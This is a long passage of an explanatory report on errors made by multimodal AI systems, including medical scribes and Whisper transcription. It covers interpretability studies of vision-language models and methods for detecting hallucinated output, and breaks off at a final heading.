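### Does serving many uses raise the stakes?

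The same model can transcribe an appointment, describe a photograph and control a robot. The argument that this raises the stakes has three parts:

- Tests in one field don't show that a model is safe in another.
- A fault in a shared model recurs in every product built on it.
- Many of the people who rely on the output can't see or hear the original.

Even within one field, results from one set of consultations can fail to hold for another. Fox and colleagues used the same three scribes on consultations from four sources. They found errors in 43.4% of notes from British recordings, 28.3% from American ones, and 18.3% and 13.5% from the two sets written for the study. The lowest figure comes from only 37 notes, but the gap between the British and American recordings is harder to dismiss. A hospital that tested its scribe only on the American recordings would expect far fewer errors than a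 British practice might get.

Narrow tools are one answer to this. A hospital can test a single-purpose program on the patients and equipment it will encounter. In England, the health service told its organisations in April 2025 to use only scribes registered as medical devices. But a narrow purpose isn't enough to protect patients. The pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise hospitals had only one job, and its good results still depended on which hospitals its X-rays came from. The protection comes from testing a program under the conditions of use, which is easier when it has only one job.

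The evidence on shared faults is mixed. *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* warns that scribes can introduce systematic biases when they turn an appointment into data. If many clinics use products built on the same model, a second opinion may only repeat the mistake. In Ontario, 12 of 20 products got a drug wrong, but this doesn't show that they shared a model, because separate models can fail on the same unclear word.

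Some faults clearly belong to a single product. Fox and colleagues found about 32 distinct errors in which a note left out a diagnosis that the doctor had stated, and all of them came from one of the three scribes given the same consultations. A shared model also lets its developer fix a fault for everyone at once. After OpenAI updated Whisper in late 2023, most of the recordings that had produced invented text no longer did.

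The difficulty of checking the original seems to me the strongest part of the argument, although that difficulty depends more on who the user is than on how many uses the model has. A blind person faces the same risk from an app that only reads labels as from a general model. A general model adds to this risk because it reaches people nobody designed or tested it for. A company testing a scribe knows that a doctor will read the note, while a company releasing a general model can't know whether the reader will be a radiologist or a patient.

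### Are people any better?

An AI scribe's notes should be compared with the notes doctors would otherwise write, which also contain errors. Fox and colleagues cite a 2025 study by a scribe vendor that found hallucinations in 31% of its AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes. If that comparison is fair, doctors writing their own notes would have had about two thirds of the AI's hallucination rate. But the vendor was judging its own product, and since it found hallucinations in a fifth of doctors' notes, it may have counted some trivial ones.

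An independent comparison favoured people more clearly. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes a study in which 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five standardised visits. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing their source, and the human notes scored higher on every visit. According to NEJM Clinician, two visits included accented speech, one had background noise, and in another the patient and clinician wore masks. On a noisy visit about back pain, human notes averaged 43.8 out of 50 and AI notes averaged 20.3, epocrates reports.

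These scores measure the quality of a whole note, including its organisation, so they aren't error rates. The clinicians also had a recording to work from and only one task. A doctor who types while talking to a patient, or who writes up 20 visits in the evening, may do worse. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025), physicians thought their scribes reduced the slips that come from listening and writing at once, although some found the editing a burden.

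The C.D. Howe Institute reports that about 90% of clinicians in a Canadian national programme found their AI scribe valuable, and about 80% reported a significant drop in mental effort. Less tired doctors may make fewer mistakes elsewhere, a benefit that comparing notes would not detect. For blind users, the alternative to an imperfect description may be waiting hours for a sighted person, or having no description at all.

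### How small error rates add up

The Canadian programme had covered more than 11.5 million appointments by June 2026. If one in 1,000 of the signed records contained a serious error, that would be more than 11,500 records.

Errors can also add up within one recording. Suppose a recogniser has a 1.4% chance of inventing text in each segment, the rate for Whisper in 2023, and a conversation has 60 segments. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

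$$1-(1-0.014)^{60}\approx0.57$$

A recogniser that is right 98.6% of the time per segment would therefore put an invention in more than half of such conversations.

The 1.4% may not be the right rate. It is the share of segments in which at least one of two runs contained an invention, and a user normally runs a recording once. The 13,140 segments made 26,280 runs, and 312 of those (1.2%) contained inventions. At that rate, the chance of at least one invention in 60 segments falls from 57% to 51%. The true rate could also be higher, because the method missed some inventions. It will differ for a newer recogniser, a noisier room or a speaker who pauses more.

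Inventions in different segments are also probably not independent, because a bad microphone affects a whole conversation. In an extreme case, one recording in ten might have an invention rate of 14% per segment and the rest a rate of zero, which would still average 1.4%. Nearly every bad recording would then contain an invention, so the chance for a recording picked at random would be 10%, not 57%.

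The notes that Fox and colleagues examined show some of this clustering. The AI models confirmed 618 errors in 565 notes, an average of 1.09 per note, but only 31% of the notes had any errors, and one had 18. If errors were scattered at random with an average of $m$ per note, a share of $1-e^{-m}$ of the notes would have at least one, which is 66% for an average of 1.09.

Much of that difference comes from double counting, because the search could report the same error more than once. When Fox and colleagues grouped the repeats, they estimated about 265 distinct errors, or 0.47 per note. Scattered at random, these errors would affect 37% of notes, not far above the actual 31%. Grouping the repeats differently left at least 352 errors, which would imply stronger clustering.

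If errors cluster, fewer patients have a faulty note, but each faulty note contains more mistakes. A doctor who finds a wrong dose in a note should check the rest of it against what she remembers, including the parts that read well.

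## What can be seen inside a multimodal model?

When a model writes the wrong dose in a note, the encoder may have lost the sound of the word, or the sound may have reached the decoder and the language prior outweighed it. The error alone doesn't show which happened. Anyone with a copy of the model's parameters can look for the cause in its activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. Some methods only describe these numbers, while others change them and measure the effect on the output, which gives much better evidence about causes.

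### Where attention falls

An attention map overlays a model's attention weights on the picture, so that patches with large weights look bright. If the bright patches cover the banana, the model may have based its answer on the banana, but the map doesn't prove that it did.

A token with a high weight can still contribute little, because attention multiplies the weight by the token's value. A token with a weight of 0.6 and a value of 0.1 adds 0.06 to the result, while one with a weight of 0.1 and a value of 5 adds 0.5. Earlier layers have also mixed information between patches, so the token at the banana's position may contain information from elsewhere in the image.

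A saliency map instead estimates how much a tiny change to each pixel would alter the answer's score. This is closer to testing what caused the answer, but a tiny change can have a different effect from removing the whole object.

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) gives another reason for caution. The attention maps of several Vision Transformers had bright spots on plain backgrounds, far from any object. In DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, the spots came from tokens whose vectors were roughly ten times as long as those of other tokens. About 2% of tokens had such long vectors, which would be four or five patches in a grid of 196. These tokens appeared only in the three largest of six model sizes, and only after a third of the training.

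Darcet and colleagues trained probes on single tokens to test what the long vectors recorded. The probes identified a patch's position 41.7% of the time from ordinary vectors, but only 22.8% from long ones. They identified the type of aircraft in a photograph 17.1% of the time from ordinary vectors and 79.1% from long ones. The researchers conclude that the model reuses patches containing little information, such as empty sky, to store information about the whole image. A bright patch of sky on the map therefore doesn't mean that the sky mattered to the answer.

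They trained the model with a few spare tokens, called registers, and the long vectors disappeared. A program that finds objects using DINOv2's features then improved from 35.3 to 55.4 on one test, but the same program did slightly worse when registers were added to a CLIP-type model. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) avoids retraining by editing the activations of the neurons that create the long vectors.

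### Neurons that respond to a thing and its name

A neuron is a single number in a layer's activations. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, 2021) described neurons in CLIP that respond to one subject in several forms. One had a high value for pictures of Spider-Man and for a picture of the word "spider". OpenAI compared it to a neuron in the human brain that responded to photographs and sketches of the actor Halle Berry and to her written name.

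These neurons help explain why writing dollar signs over a photograph of a dog could make CLIP classify it as a piggy bank. A neuron for finance responded to both piggy banks and the string "$$$". The version of CLIP in this work had a convolutional image encoder, so the result doesn't depend on the Transformer design.

Many neurons are harder to name because they respond to unrelated things, such as ships and cars. One explanation is that a network records more properties than it has neurons, so properties have to share neurons.

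### Splitting activations into features

A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these overlapping properties. It turns an activation vector $h$ into a longer list $z$, in which most entries are zero, and then rebuilds the vector from the list:

$$z=\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of $z$ is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that the feature adds to the rebuilt vector. Training lowers

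$$\mathcal L=\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j z_j$$

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the activation, and the second penalises using many features or strong ones. Suppose an activation is (3, 4) and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two directions can rebuild it with strengths of 3 and 4, which add up to 7. The third can rebuild it alone with a strength of 5. Both versions are exact, so only the second term differs, and it is lower for the single feature.

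Researchers name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. The name is their interpretation, and it doesn't show that the model uses the feature to produce its answer. To test that, they have to change the feature and see whether the output changes.

### Reading the middle layers as words

The final step of a language model turns a vector into a score, called a logit, for every entry in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies that step to the vector from an earlier layer, as though the model had stopped there. If "yellow" scores highest in layer 10 and "blue" in layer 20, the top-scoring word changed somewhere between those layers.

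*Beyond Transcription* (Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues, 2025) applied the logit lens to Whisper large-v3 and to Qwen2-Audio, which joins Whisper's encoder to a language model. In both models, the probability of the token eventually output stayed low until about layer 20, then rose sharply.

They also passed the output of an earlier layer of Whisper's encoder straight to the decoder, skipping the layers after it. One recording began "Yes, I need repose", but the decoder produced "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom" when given the output of layer 26 of 32. In Qwen2-Audio, the sentence "Kids are talking by the door" appeared for 390 of 400 recordings in three languages. The researchers think the model had memorised it from a training set.

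The decoders weren't trained on the output of these earlier layers, so their text isn't a reliable translation of what the layers contain. It does show what the decoders produce when they can't make much use of the sound, and much of that text is fluent but wrong.

### Swapping activations between two runs

Activation patching tests causes. For a banana that someone has recoloured blue, it works like this:

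1. Run the model on an ordinary picture of a yellow banana and save its activations.
2. Run it on the blue banana and record how strongly it prefers "yellow" to "blue".
3. Run it on the blue banana again, but replace the activation at one layer and position with the saved one.
4. Compare the preferences from steps 2 and 3.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), which applies the method to robot models, defines the effect at layer $\ell$ as the difference between two measurements:

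$$\text{effect}(\ell)=m_{\text{patched}}(\ell)-m_{\text{blue}}$$

Here $m_{\text{blue}}$ is the preference from step 2, and $m_{\text{patched}}(\ell)$ is the preference from step 3. If the score for "yellow" minus the score for "blue" rises from −3 to 1, the effect is 4.

Each combination of layer and position needs its own run. In the example of LLaVA-1.5 with 584 tokens and 32 layers, testing them all for one question would take 18,688 extra runs. The results depend on the choice of the two inputs, the measure and the size of the replaced part, according to *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026).

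### Blue bananas in ten models

In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) combined these methods to find out why a model shown a blue banana might answer "yellow". They tested ten open models with up to 72 billion parameters on 493 pictures of objects in unusual colours.

The researchers used the logit lens to score several spellings of the two colours at each layer. They recorded the layer at which the colour in the picture took the lead and whether it still led at the last layer. They then compared the activations for the altered and ordinary pictures at a point before the lead changed. If the model failed because it had lost information about the picture's colour, the two sets of activations should have been closer together in failures than in successes.

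The table shows six of the models. "Distance ratio" is the average distance between the activations in successes divided by the average in failures. The last two columns give the percentage of answers that patching changed from the colour in the picture to the usual one.

| Model | Picture's colour leads at last layer | How far through the layers it takes the lead | Distance ratio | All tokens patched | Only image tokens patched |
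|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 91% | 42% | 1.20 | 78% | 77% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 96% | 60% | 1.00 | 68% | 67% |
| InternVL2 8B | 58% | 66% | 0.96 | 63% | 51% |
| InternVL2 26B | 87% | 37% | 0.99 | 72% | 72% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 75% | 71% | 1.02 | 82% | 57% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 96% | 57% | 0.96 | 84% | 84% |

Across all ten models, the distance ratio stayed between 0.81 and 1.20. Probes could detect the colour from activations only a tenth of the way through the layers. They scored at least 0.86 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1, and their confidence was almost the same on successes and failures. The distance between the activations scored only 0.528 on the same scale at predicting whether a model would prefer the picture's colour. This is good evidence that the activations usually still contained the picture's colour when a model preferred the wrong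 one.

The labels for success and failure are less certain. The logit lens showed InternVL2 8B favouring the picture's colour in only 58% of cases, but the model scored 83.6% on 293 of the same pictures in a later experiment. Some answers labelled as failures were therefore probably correct, and were perhaps mislabelled because the colour wasn't the first word of the reply.

### What the patching can and can't explain

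Nooralahzadeh and colleagues patched nine of the models, using 100 pictures for each. Replacing every token's activation at one layer changed 60% to 84% of the answers from the colour shown to the usual colour. Once every token has its activation from the yellow banana, the later layers calculate what they would for a yellow banana, so "yellow" is the expected first word.

Replacing only the text tokens changed at most 2% of answers, and replacing only the last token, the usual method for text models, changed at most 1%. Replacing only the image tokens produced most of the full effect, and all of it in the three larger models. So at that layer, the colour information that decides the answer is still spread over the image tokens.

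No patch changed an answer from "yellow" to "blue", which the researchers take as evidence that the effect runs in one direction. But the saved activations came from ordinary pictures, so nothing in them favored the answer "blue". The patches also don't show why some blue bananas get the answer "yellow". To test that, researchers could take a picture and two differently worded questions about it, one that the model answers correctly and one that it gets wrong, and insert activations saved from the first question into the second.

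The study also reports that the gap between the two colours' scores at the last layer predicts which models succeed most often. This is almost true by definition, because a model succeeds when the picture's colour has the higher score.

### How much did changing the activations help?

If the colour is present but outweighed, strengthening it should correct some answers. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tried this in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using a method called steering. They subtracted the average activations for ordinary pictures from the average for altered ones, then added a multiple of the difference to every token's activations. They also steered with a sparse autoencoder, strengthening 50 features that were more active for the altered pictures and weakening 50 that were more active for the ordinary ones.

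With the best settings, steering raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.8 percentage points. The largest gain, in InternVL2, came from 14 corrected answers and three new errors among 293 pictures. The researchers tried five layers per model and reported the best result, so the gains on new pictures may be smaller. Steering worked best in early layers and did almost nothing at the layer where InternVL2's preference changed.

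A direction calculated from pictures of wrongly coloured objects might also push a model towards unusual answers in general. Before using it, a developer would need to check that the model still answers "yellow" when asked the colour of an ordinary yellow banana.

### The heads that supply the usual colour

Models can also make the opposite mistake. A model shown a blue strawberry and asked what colour strawberries usually are may answer "blue". *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models with 3 to 10 billion parameters on 469 recoloured pictures. The models gave the usual colour at least 91% of the time when the picture was ordinary, but only 18% to 56% when it was recoloured.

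The researchers kept the picture the same and changed the question from asking about the colour "here" to asking about the colour "usually". They then swapped activations at the last token between the two runs. Patching the last token worked, unlike in the blue-banana study, probably because the question determined which colour the model should report and the patches reached later layers.

Between 2.5% and 4.8% of attention heads had a strong effect. Setting to zero the output of the heads that promoted the answer changed 68% to 96% of answers about the usual colour to the colour in the picture, but changed only 0.8% to 7.5% of answers about the colour shown. In these models, then, the answer matches the picture unless a small set of heads promotes the usual colour.

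This fits the blue-banana results, where the answer also matched the picture's colour in most cases. Lietzow and colleagues analysed only pictures for which the model had answered both questions correctly. The same heads may also be involved when a model wrongly answers "yellow", but it is not yet known whether switching them off would correct those answers.

### Lost, or present and outweighed?

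A banana's colour covers many patches, so an encoder is unlikely to lose it. The probes described earlier could detect overlapping circles and count extra legs, but these are also fairly large shapes. The results don't extend to print that became too small to read before it reached the encoder, or to two photographs to which CLIP gives nearly the same vector. The title *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* is fair for the colours in that study but too broad for pictures in general.

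In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and tried to distinguish failures to recognise the subject of an image from failures to know facts about that subject. One model mistook Mukden Palace, in Shenyang, for the Forbidden City and so placed it in Beijing. In another question, the model recognised a pale tussock moth but gave the wrong native region.

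If a model incorrectly answers a factual question about something in a picture, the researchers check whether it says yes to the right name for the thing and no to three wrong ones. If it passes, they put the name into the original question and ask again. A correct answer now suggests that the model had the fact but couldn't retrieve it from the picture. They also blur and degrade photographs of things the model recognises until it no longer recognises them.

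On questions about celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings, the models failed to recognise the subject in 9% to 23% of cases. In another 37% to 38%, they recognised it but answered wrongly even when the question included the name. In 14% to 21%, they answered correctly only when the question included the name. The researchers had removed every question that any of the models could answer without the picture, so these rates don't reflect everyday use.

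They then trained probes to predict the kind of failure before the model wrote anything. The probes scored 97.0 at separating degraded photographs from clear photographs of unfamiliar things, where guessing would score 31.4. They might have done this partly by detecting blur or noise. They scored only 53.5, against 49.8 for guessing, at separating facts the model lacked from facts it could give once it had the name.

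The researchers describe their labels as practical diagnoses, not proof of causes. A model may recognise a moth well enough to accept its name but not well enough to answer a detailed question about it. One advantage of the questions over patching is that anyone can ask them, even of a closed model. A user who gets an odd answer about a building can ask which building it is, check the name, and repeat the question with the right name.

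### Switching off Whisper's heads

Researchers have found parts of a model whose removal makes a large difference to how much speech it invents. In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) ran Whisper large-v3 on 8,732 short clips of city noise. The model produced text for 99.97% of them, and for more than half that text was "so".

The decoder has 20 self-attention heads in each of its 32 layers. The researchers switched off head 0 in every layer, then head 1 in every layer, and so on. Switching off heads 1, 6 and 11 together reduced the share of clips for which the decoder produced any text to 24.1%. But the word error rate on LibriSpeech's clean recordings rose from 2.1% to 3.6%, so those heads also help with real speech.

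Retraining these heads worked better. Wang and colleagues froze the rest of the model and fine-tuned the heads on 105 hours of noise with empty transcripts. The share of noise clips for which the model wrote text fell to 15.5%, while its word error rate on speech stayed at 2.2%. When they fine-tuned the whole decoder the same way, the model almost entirely stopped writing text for noise, but its word error rate on speech reached 100%.

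The paper calls these three "crazy heads", which makes the fault sound more localised than it is. The label covers three heads in each of 32 layers, or 96 heads in total, which is 15% of the decoder's self-attention heads. Their effects also aren't additive, since switching off heads 1 and 11 together left more invented text than switching off head 1 alone.

### What Whisper's layers record about noise and words

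Whisper's activations differ between speech and noise even when it transcribes the noise as words. Glazer and colleagues trained probes on the decoder's activations to tell speech from noise clips that Whisper had transcribed as coherent words. The probes were 100% accurate from layer 10 to layer 28. The speech and the noise came from different collections, so differences in recording may have made the task easier. Still, the result resembles the one for blue bananas, in that the model contained the relevant information but wrote the wrong text.

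To study misheard words, the same researchers created 700 sentences in which an unexpected word sounds like a more likely one, such as "white lice" for "white rice". Whisper transcribed the more likely word in 153 of them. The researchers then replaced the activations of one component at a time with activations from white noise. For 136 of the 153 sentences, at least one of these replacements produced the right word.

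Changing parts of the encoder corrected 130 sentences, slightly more than changing parts of the decoder. Glazer and colleagues conclude that expectations about words already influence the encoder, which many people assume deals only with sound. That is plausible, but they tried many components on each sentence, and with two such similar words, almost any disturbance might sometimes make the model switch from one to the other. A user who doesn't know the right word also can't use the test to find out which component to disturb.

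Repetition was easier to trace to specific parts of the model. On 102 recordings that made Whisper repeat itself, replacing the output of the attention step that brings audio information into layer 23 of the decoder stopped 76% of the loops. Intervening on a single attention head in layer 18 stopped 78%.

### Steering Whisper away from inventions

In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) changed Whisper's encoder without retraining it. Their sparse autoencoders convert each vector of 1,280 numbers into 10,240 features, of which 50 are active at a time. They used a simple classifier to find the ten features that best predicted whether Whisper would treat noise as speech. They then strengthened or weakened those features and passed the rebuilt vectors on.

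The table shows the results for large-v3. The first column of numbers is the percentage of 26,963 non-speech clips that got past Whisper's own check for silence. The other columns show word error rates on LibriSpeech and character error rates on two sets of Chinese speech.

| Version | Noise treated as speech | English, clean | English, other | Chinese, FLEURS | Chinese, AISHELL-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
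| Unchanged | 86.88 | 2.11 | 4.02 | 9.29 | 10.54 |
| Steered in the last encoder layer | 29.03 | 2.38 | 4.87 | 42.87 | 39.27 |
| Steered in two layers | 27.33 | 3.70 | 7.58 | 59.92 | 66.24 |

The main result is a fall in the rate of false speech from 86.88% to 27.33%, but the setting that achieves it nearly doubles the English error rates and makes Chinese transcripts almost useless. Steering only the last layer reduces false speech nearly as much and raises English error rates much less, but it still gets about four in ten Chinese characters wrong.

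The autoencoder causes some of this damage by itself. Passing activations through it without changing any features raised the Chinese error rate on FLEURS from 9.3% to 19.1%, averaged over the layers. Aparin and colleagues suggest this is because the autoencoder hadn't been trained on Chinese speech. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues avoided this kind of damage by adding only the change in the rebuilt vector to the original activation, which might also help here.

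The percentages can't be compared directly with those in *Calm-Whisper*, which counted any text as an error. Aparin and colleagues instead used Whisper's estimates of silence and confidence. Some of the non-speech clips also came from a collection that includes human voices, so Whisper may have been right to treat a few of them as speech.

### What a user can do with this today

These methods need access to a model's activations. Anyone can download Whisper or one of the open vision-language models, and a developer with a suitable graphics processor could repeat most of the experiments. A company that transcribes only English calls might try retraining Whisper's three heads or steering its last encoder layer, then test the result on its own recordings. The steered version is unsuitable for a company with Chinese-speaking customers.

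For pictures, the practical benefit is smaller. The gain on recoloured objects was at most 3.8 points, whereas using a larger InternVL2 model in the same study raised the rate of favouring the picture's colour from 58% to 87%. The steering experiments covered only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the same layer or strength may not work in another model.

Customers of closed models such as GPT-6 Astra can't patch or steer them, because they don't have access to the activations. The developers could run these tests, but outsiders would have to rely on their reports. The blue-banana results held in models with several kinds of encoder and up to 72 billion parameters, so a closed model may well work similarly. The same error in a closed model wouldn't prove this, because a model that calls a blue banana "yellow" could have lost the colour in its encoder.

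## Can errors be caught before someone relies on them?

Customers of closed models can't examine activations, but they can run a model again, change its input or compare its output with the original. Many of these checks score how suspicious each answer is, and researchers usually rate the scores by AUROC. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect check gives 1.

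### Asking the same question ten times

A model that is uncertain of an answer will often give a different one on another run. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) measured this variation to detect hallucinations in text-only models. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the correct protein variant, G12C, and sometimes G12D.

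The method collects several answers and groups those with the same meaning, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a language model judges. The semantic entropy is then

$$SE=-\sum_c p(c)\,\ln p(c)$$

where $p(c)$ is the probability of the meaning in group $c$. In the simplest version, this is just the share of answers in the group, so the method needs only the model's output.

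Suppose a model reads the handwritten cake recipe ten times and gives the baking powder as a teaspoon six times, a tablespoon three times and two teaspoons once. The semantic entropy is 0.6 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.1 × 2.30, or about 0.90. It can range from 0, if all ten answers match, to 2.30, if all ten differ.

Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of models and question sets, compared with 0.691 for a version that treated each wording as a separate answer. Grouping answers by meaning can also cause false alarms. In one example, the method treated answers as disagreeing because some gave the full date a television service launched and others gave only the year.

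Farquhar and colleagues designed the measure for arbitrary errors, which change from run to run, so it can't find an error that the model makes every time. If the model has a 0.98 probability of reading "teaspoon" on each run, it will read "teaspoon" on all ten runs 82% of the time, whatever is on the card. Models make many errors of this kind with pictures. When Gemini 1.5 Pro miscounted the circles in a picture of more than five overlapping circles, it nearly always answered "5".

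### Adding noise to the picture

In *Visual Semantic Entropy*, Huy, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested repeated sampling on VILP, a test with pictures that contradict the answer suggested by the question. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.535 for a Qwen model. The researchers used the logit lens to measure how strongly the image tokens pointed to particular words. Among wrong answers, semantic entropy was low when the tokens pointed strongly to certain words and high when they did not.

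Their alternative keeps the question the same and runs the model on ten copies of the picture, each with a little random noise added. It groups the answers by meaning, chooses a typical answer $p_k$ from each group and calculates

$$u=\sum_{k\neq k'}w_k\,w_{k'}\,d(p_k,p_{k'})$$

where $w_k$ is the group's share of the answers and $d$ measures how much two answers differ in meaning. The table compares the AUROC of this method with that of semantic entropy and of simply asking the model how confident it is. A-OKVQA contains questions that need general knowledge, and the last test is the one with five-legged animals and altered logos.

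| Test | Model | Stated confidence | Semantic entropy | With image noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.635 | 0.702 | 0.783 |
| A-OKVQA | Gemma 3 4B | 0.654 | 0.732 | 0.778 |
| VILP | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.521 | 0.535 | 0.650 |
| VILP | Gemma 3 4B | 0.503 | 0.660 | 0.665 |
| Altered animals, logos and others | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.722 | 0.728 | 0.826 |
| Altered animals, logos and others | Gemma 3 4B | 0.600 | 0.700 | 0.776 |

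Noise helped in every row, though hardly at all for Gemma on VILP. On that test, asking either model how confident it was worked about as well as chance.

On A-OKVQA, the grouping method had an AUROC of 0.711 without noise, 0.752 with noise only outside the relevant objects, and 0.791 with noise only on them. Huy and colleagues take the difference between the last two scores as evidence that the method measures ambiguity in the picture. But noise outside the objects also raised the score, so part of the signal may be general instability.

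Rewording the question is a less suitable check. When the researchers varied both the wording and the picture, the answers grouped more by wording than by picture, so disagreement among the answers mostly reflected the model's sensitivity to phrasing.

Other methods compare a model's answers to clean and altered pictures. *HEDGE* (2025) uses distorted copies, and *VIHD* (2026) hides some of the image tokens when a model answers medical questions. Hiding tokens rarely changes the answer to a general question, such as which type of scan it is, but can easily change the answer to a detailed one, and *VIHD* accounts for this. All these methods multiply the computation needed. With ten noisy copies, the model runs 11 times for one answer.

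### Taking the picture away

A check that takes less work is to run the model once with the picture and once without it. If the answer changes, the picture affected it. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have used the picture, or its guess without the picture may already have matched what the picture shows, so many of the answers this check flags will be correct.

*Mirage Probes* used this comparison to label examples for probes on a model's activations. A response counted as mirage-like if the model gave the same answer with and without the picture and the two responses used similar words. It counted as not mirage-like if, without the picture, the model said the picture was missing or expressed uncertainty. The researchers left out responses where the model described a picture it hadn't been given but changed its answer or description when given it. The paper acknowledges that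 the labels are only a proxy for whether the model used the picture.

The researchers reworded each question four times and looked for cases where the label changed although the picture and the meaning had not. Simple probes trained on these cases, using the main activations of two open models, were right 57% to 75% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A classifier that read only the text of the responses scored 45% to 67%, so the activations contained some information that the text did not. When the researchers used all the labelled examples, the text classifier often beat the simple probes, which suggests that many of the labels could be predicted from differences in wording.

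Probes trained on the difference between activations with and without the picture did much better, at 71% to 97%. But they need a second run without the picture, and the labels came from comparing the same two runs. A user who has both answers could compare them directly, so it's unclear how much these probes add.

### Does the picture fit the question?

Some failures are easier to define, such as a failed upload or a clinic attaching the wrong patient's scan. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that checks for these failures before the model answers. It compares the question with each patch of the picture at every layer of a CLIP encoder. When the picture fits the question, the best-matching patches usually become more similar to the question in later layers. The check takes about 0.17 seconds and needs no access to the model that will answer.

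The check was tested on 19,004 examples from ten sets of questions. A quarter of the examples had the right picture, a quarter had a wrong picture of the same kind, a quarter had a wrong picture of a different kind, and a quarter had a black image. The check accepted an invalid picture in 7.5% of all examples, or 10% of the examples with invalid pictures.

The check's usefulness also depends on how many valid pictures it refuses. It sorted 83.5% of the examples correctly into related, unrelated and blank. Invalid pictures that it let through made up 7.5% of all examples, so valid pictures that it refused made up at most 9%. Only 25% of the examples were valid pictures, so it may have refused up to 36% of them. If one upload in 100 were invalid, then in 10,000 uploads the check would stop about 90 of the 100 invalid pictures, but it might also refuse as many as 3,560 valid ones.

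Developers can also train the model itself to decline to answer when the picture is missing or wrong. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* paired each training question with its own picture, a blank one, and wrong pictures of the same and different kinds. Across ten models, the share of invalid pictures that led to a mirage fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. The trained models no longer described blank images, but wrong pictures of the same kind could still lead to mirages. The models also declined to answer questions about some valid pictures. Neither method is designed to catch a misreading of a valid picture, such as a wrong dose read from the correct label.

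### A detector that mostly measures word position

Many proposed detectors use signals that the model already produces while writing, such as how much attention each word gives to the image. They are attractive because the model has to run only once. In *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested seven such methods on captions that six open models wrote for 5,000 photographs. The methods had to identify objects that a caption mentioned but the photograph didn't contain.

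They compared the detectors with a rule that ignores the picture and the words. Models invent more objects towards the end of a caption, so the rule scores each object by how far through the caption it appears. Its average AUROC was 0.805, compared with 0.813 for the best internal method. On both LLaVA models, the rule beat every detector. It did less well on newer models such as Gemma 4, where it scored 0.727 and the best internal method scored 0.802.

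Four of the five methods that use activations or attention gave scores that closely followed an object's position in the text. To find out why, Chen and colleagues either deleted the sentences before an object, which moved it forward, or replaced them with uninformative text, which kept it in roughly the same place. For the two methods based on attention, position accounted for 93% and 98% of the fall in the score. A detector that relies on position is likely to overlook an object invented in the first sentence. With one prompt they tried, such detectors did little better than chance.

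### Finding the wrong word in a long description

A reader who is warned only that a 200-word description contains a mistake still has to find it. *DetailVerifyBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could mark the exact words that were wrong. Gemini 3 Pro wrote descriptions of 1,000 images, people corrected them, and the words they changed became the answer key. Errors appeared in 26% of the descriptions of natural scenes and 90% of the descriptions of film posters.

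The test uses precision (the share of marked words that are wrong), recall (the share of wrong words that the model marks) and F1, which combines the two:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If a description has 10 wrong words and a model marks 20 words, including 5 of the wrong ones, precision is 0.25, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.33. The researchers also had a model insert errors into the corrected descriptions, and discarded any that another model could find without the image. The table gives F1 for both kinds of error.

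| Model | Real errors | Inserted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 397B | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.12 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

The best model marked only 16% of the words that were actually wrong, and most of the words it marked were correct. Wang and colleagues suggest that inserted errors are easier to detect because they are small changes to a clean text, whereas real errors are tied to how a model wrote the whole description. Developers who test a checker only on inserted errors will therefore probably overestimate how well it works.

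In *ZINA*, Wada, Matsuda and colleagues use one model to find wrong phrases and another to review them and suggest corrections. They report an F1 of 45 out of 100, against 29 for GPT-4o. But the checker also receives a detailed description of the picture written by a person. GPT-4o scored 27 with that description and no picture, so it was mostly comparing two texts. The method could help a developer who already has human descriptions to test against, but not a blind person with a new photograph, who has no such description. Wada and colleagues also say that their system often misses errors.

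### Asking a second model

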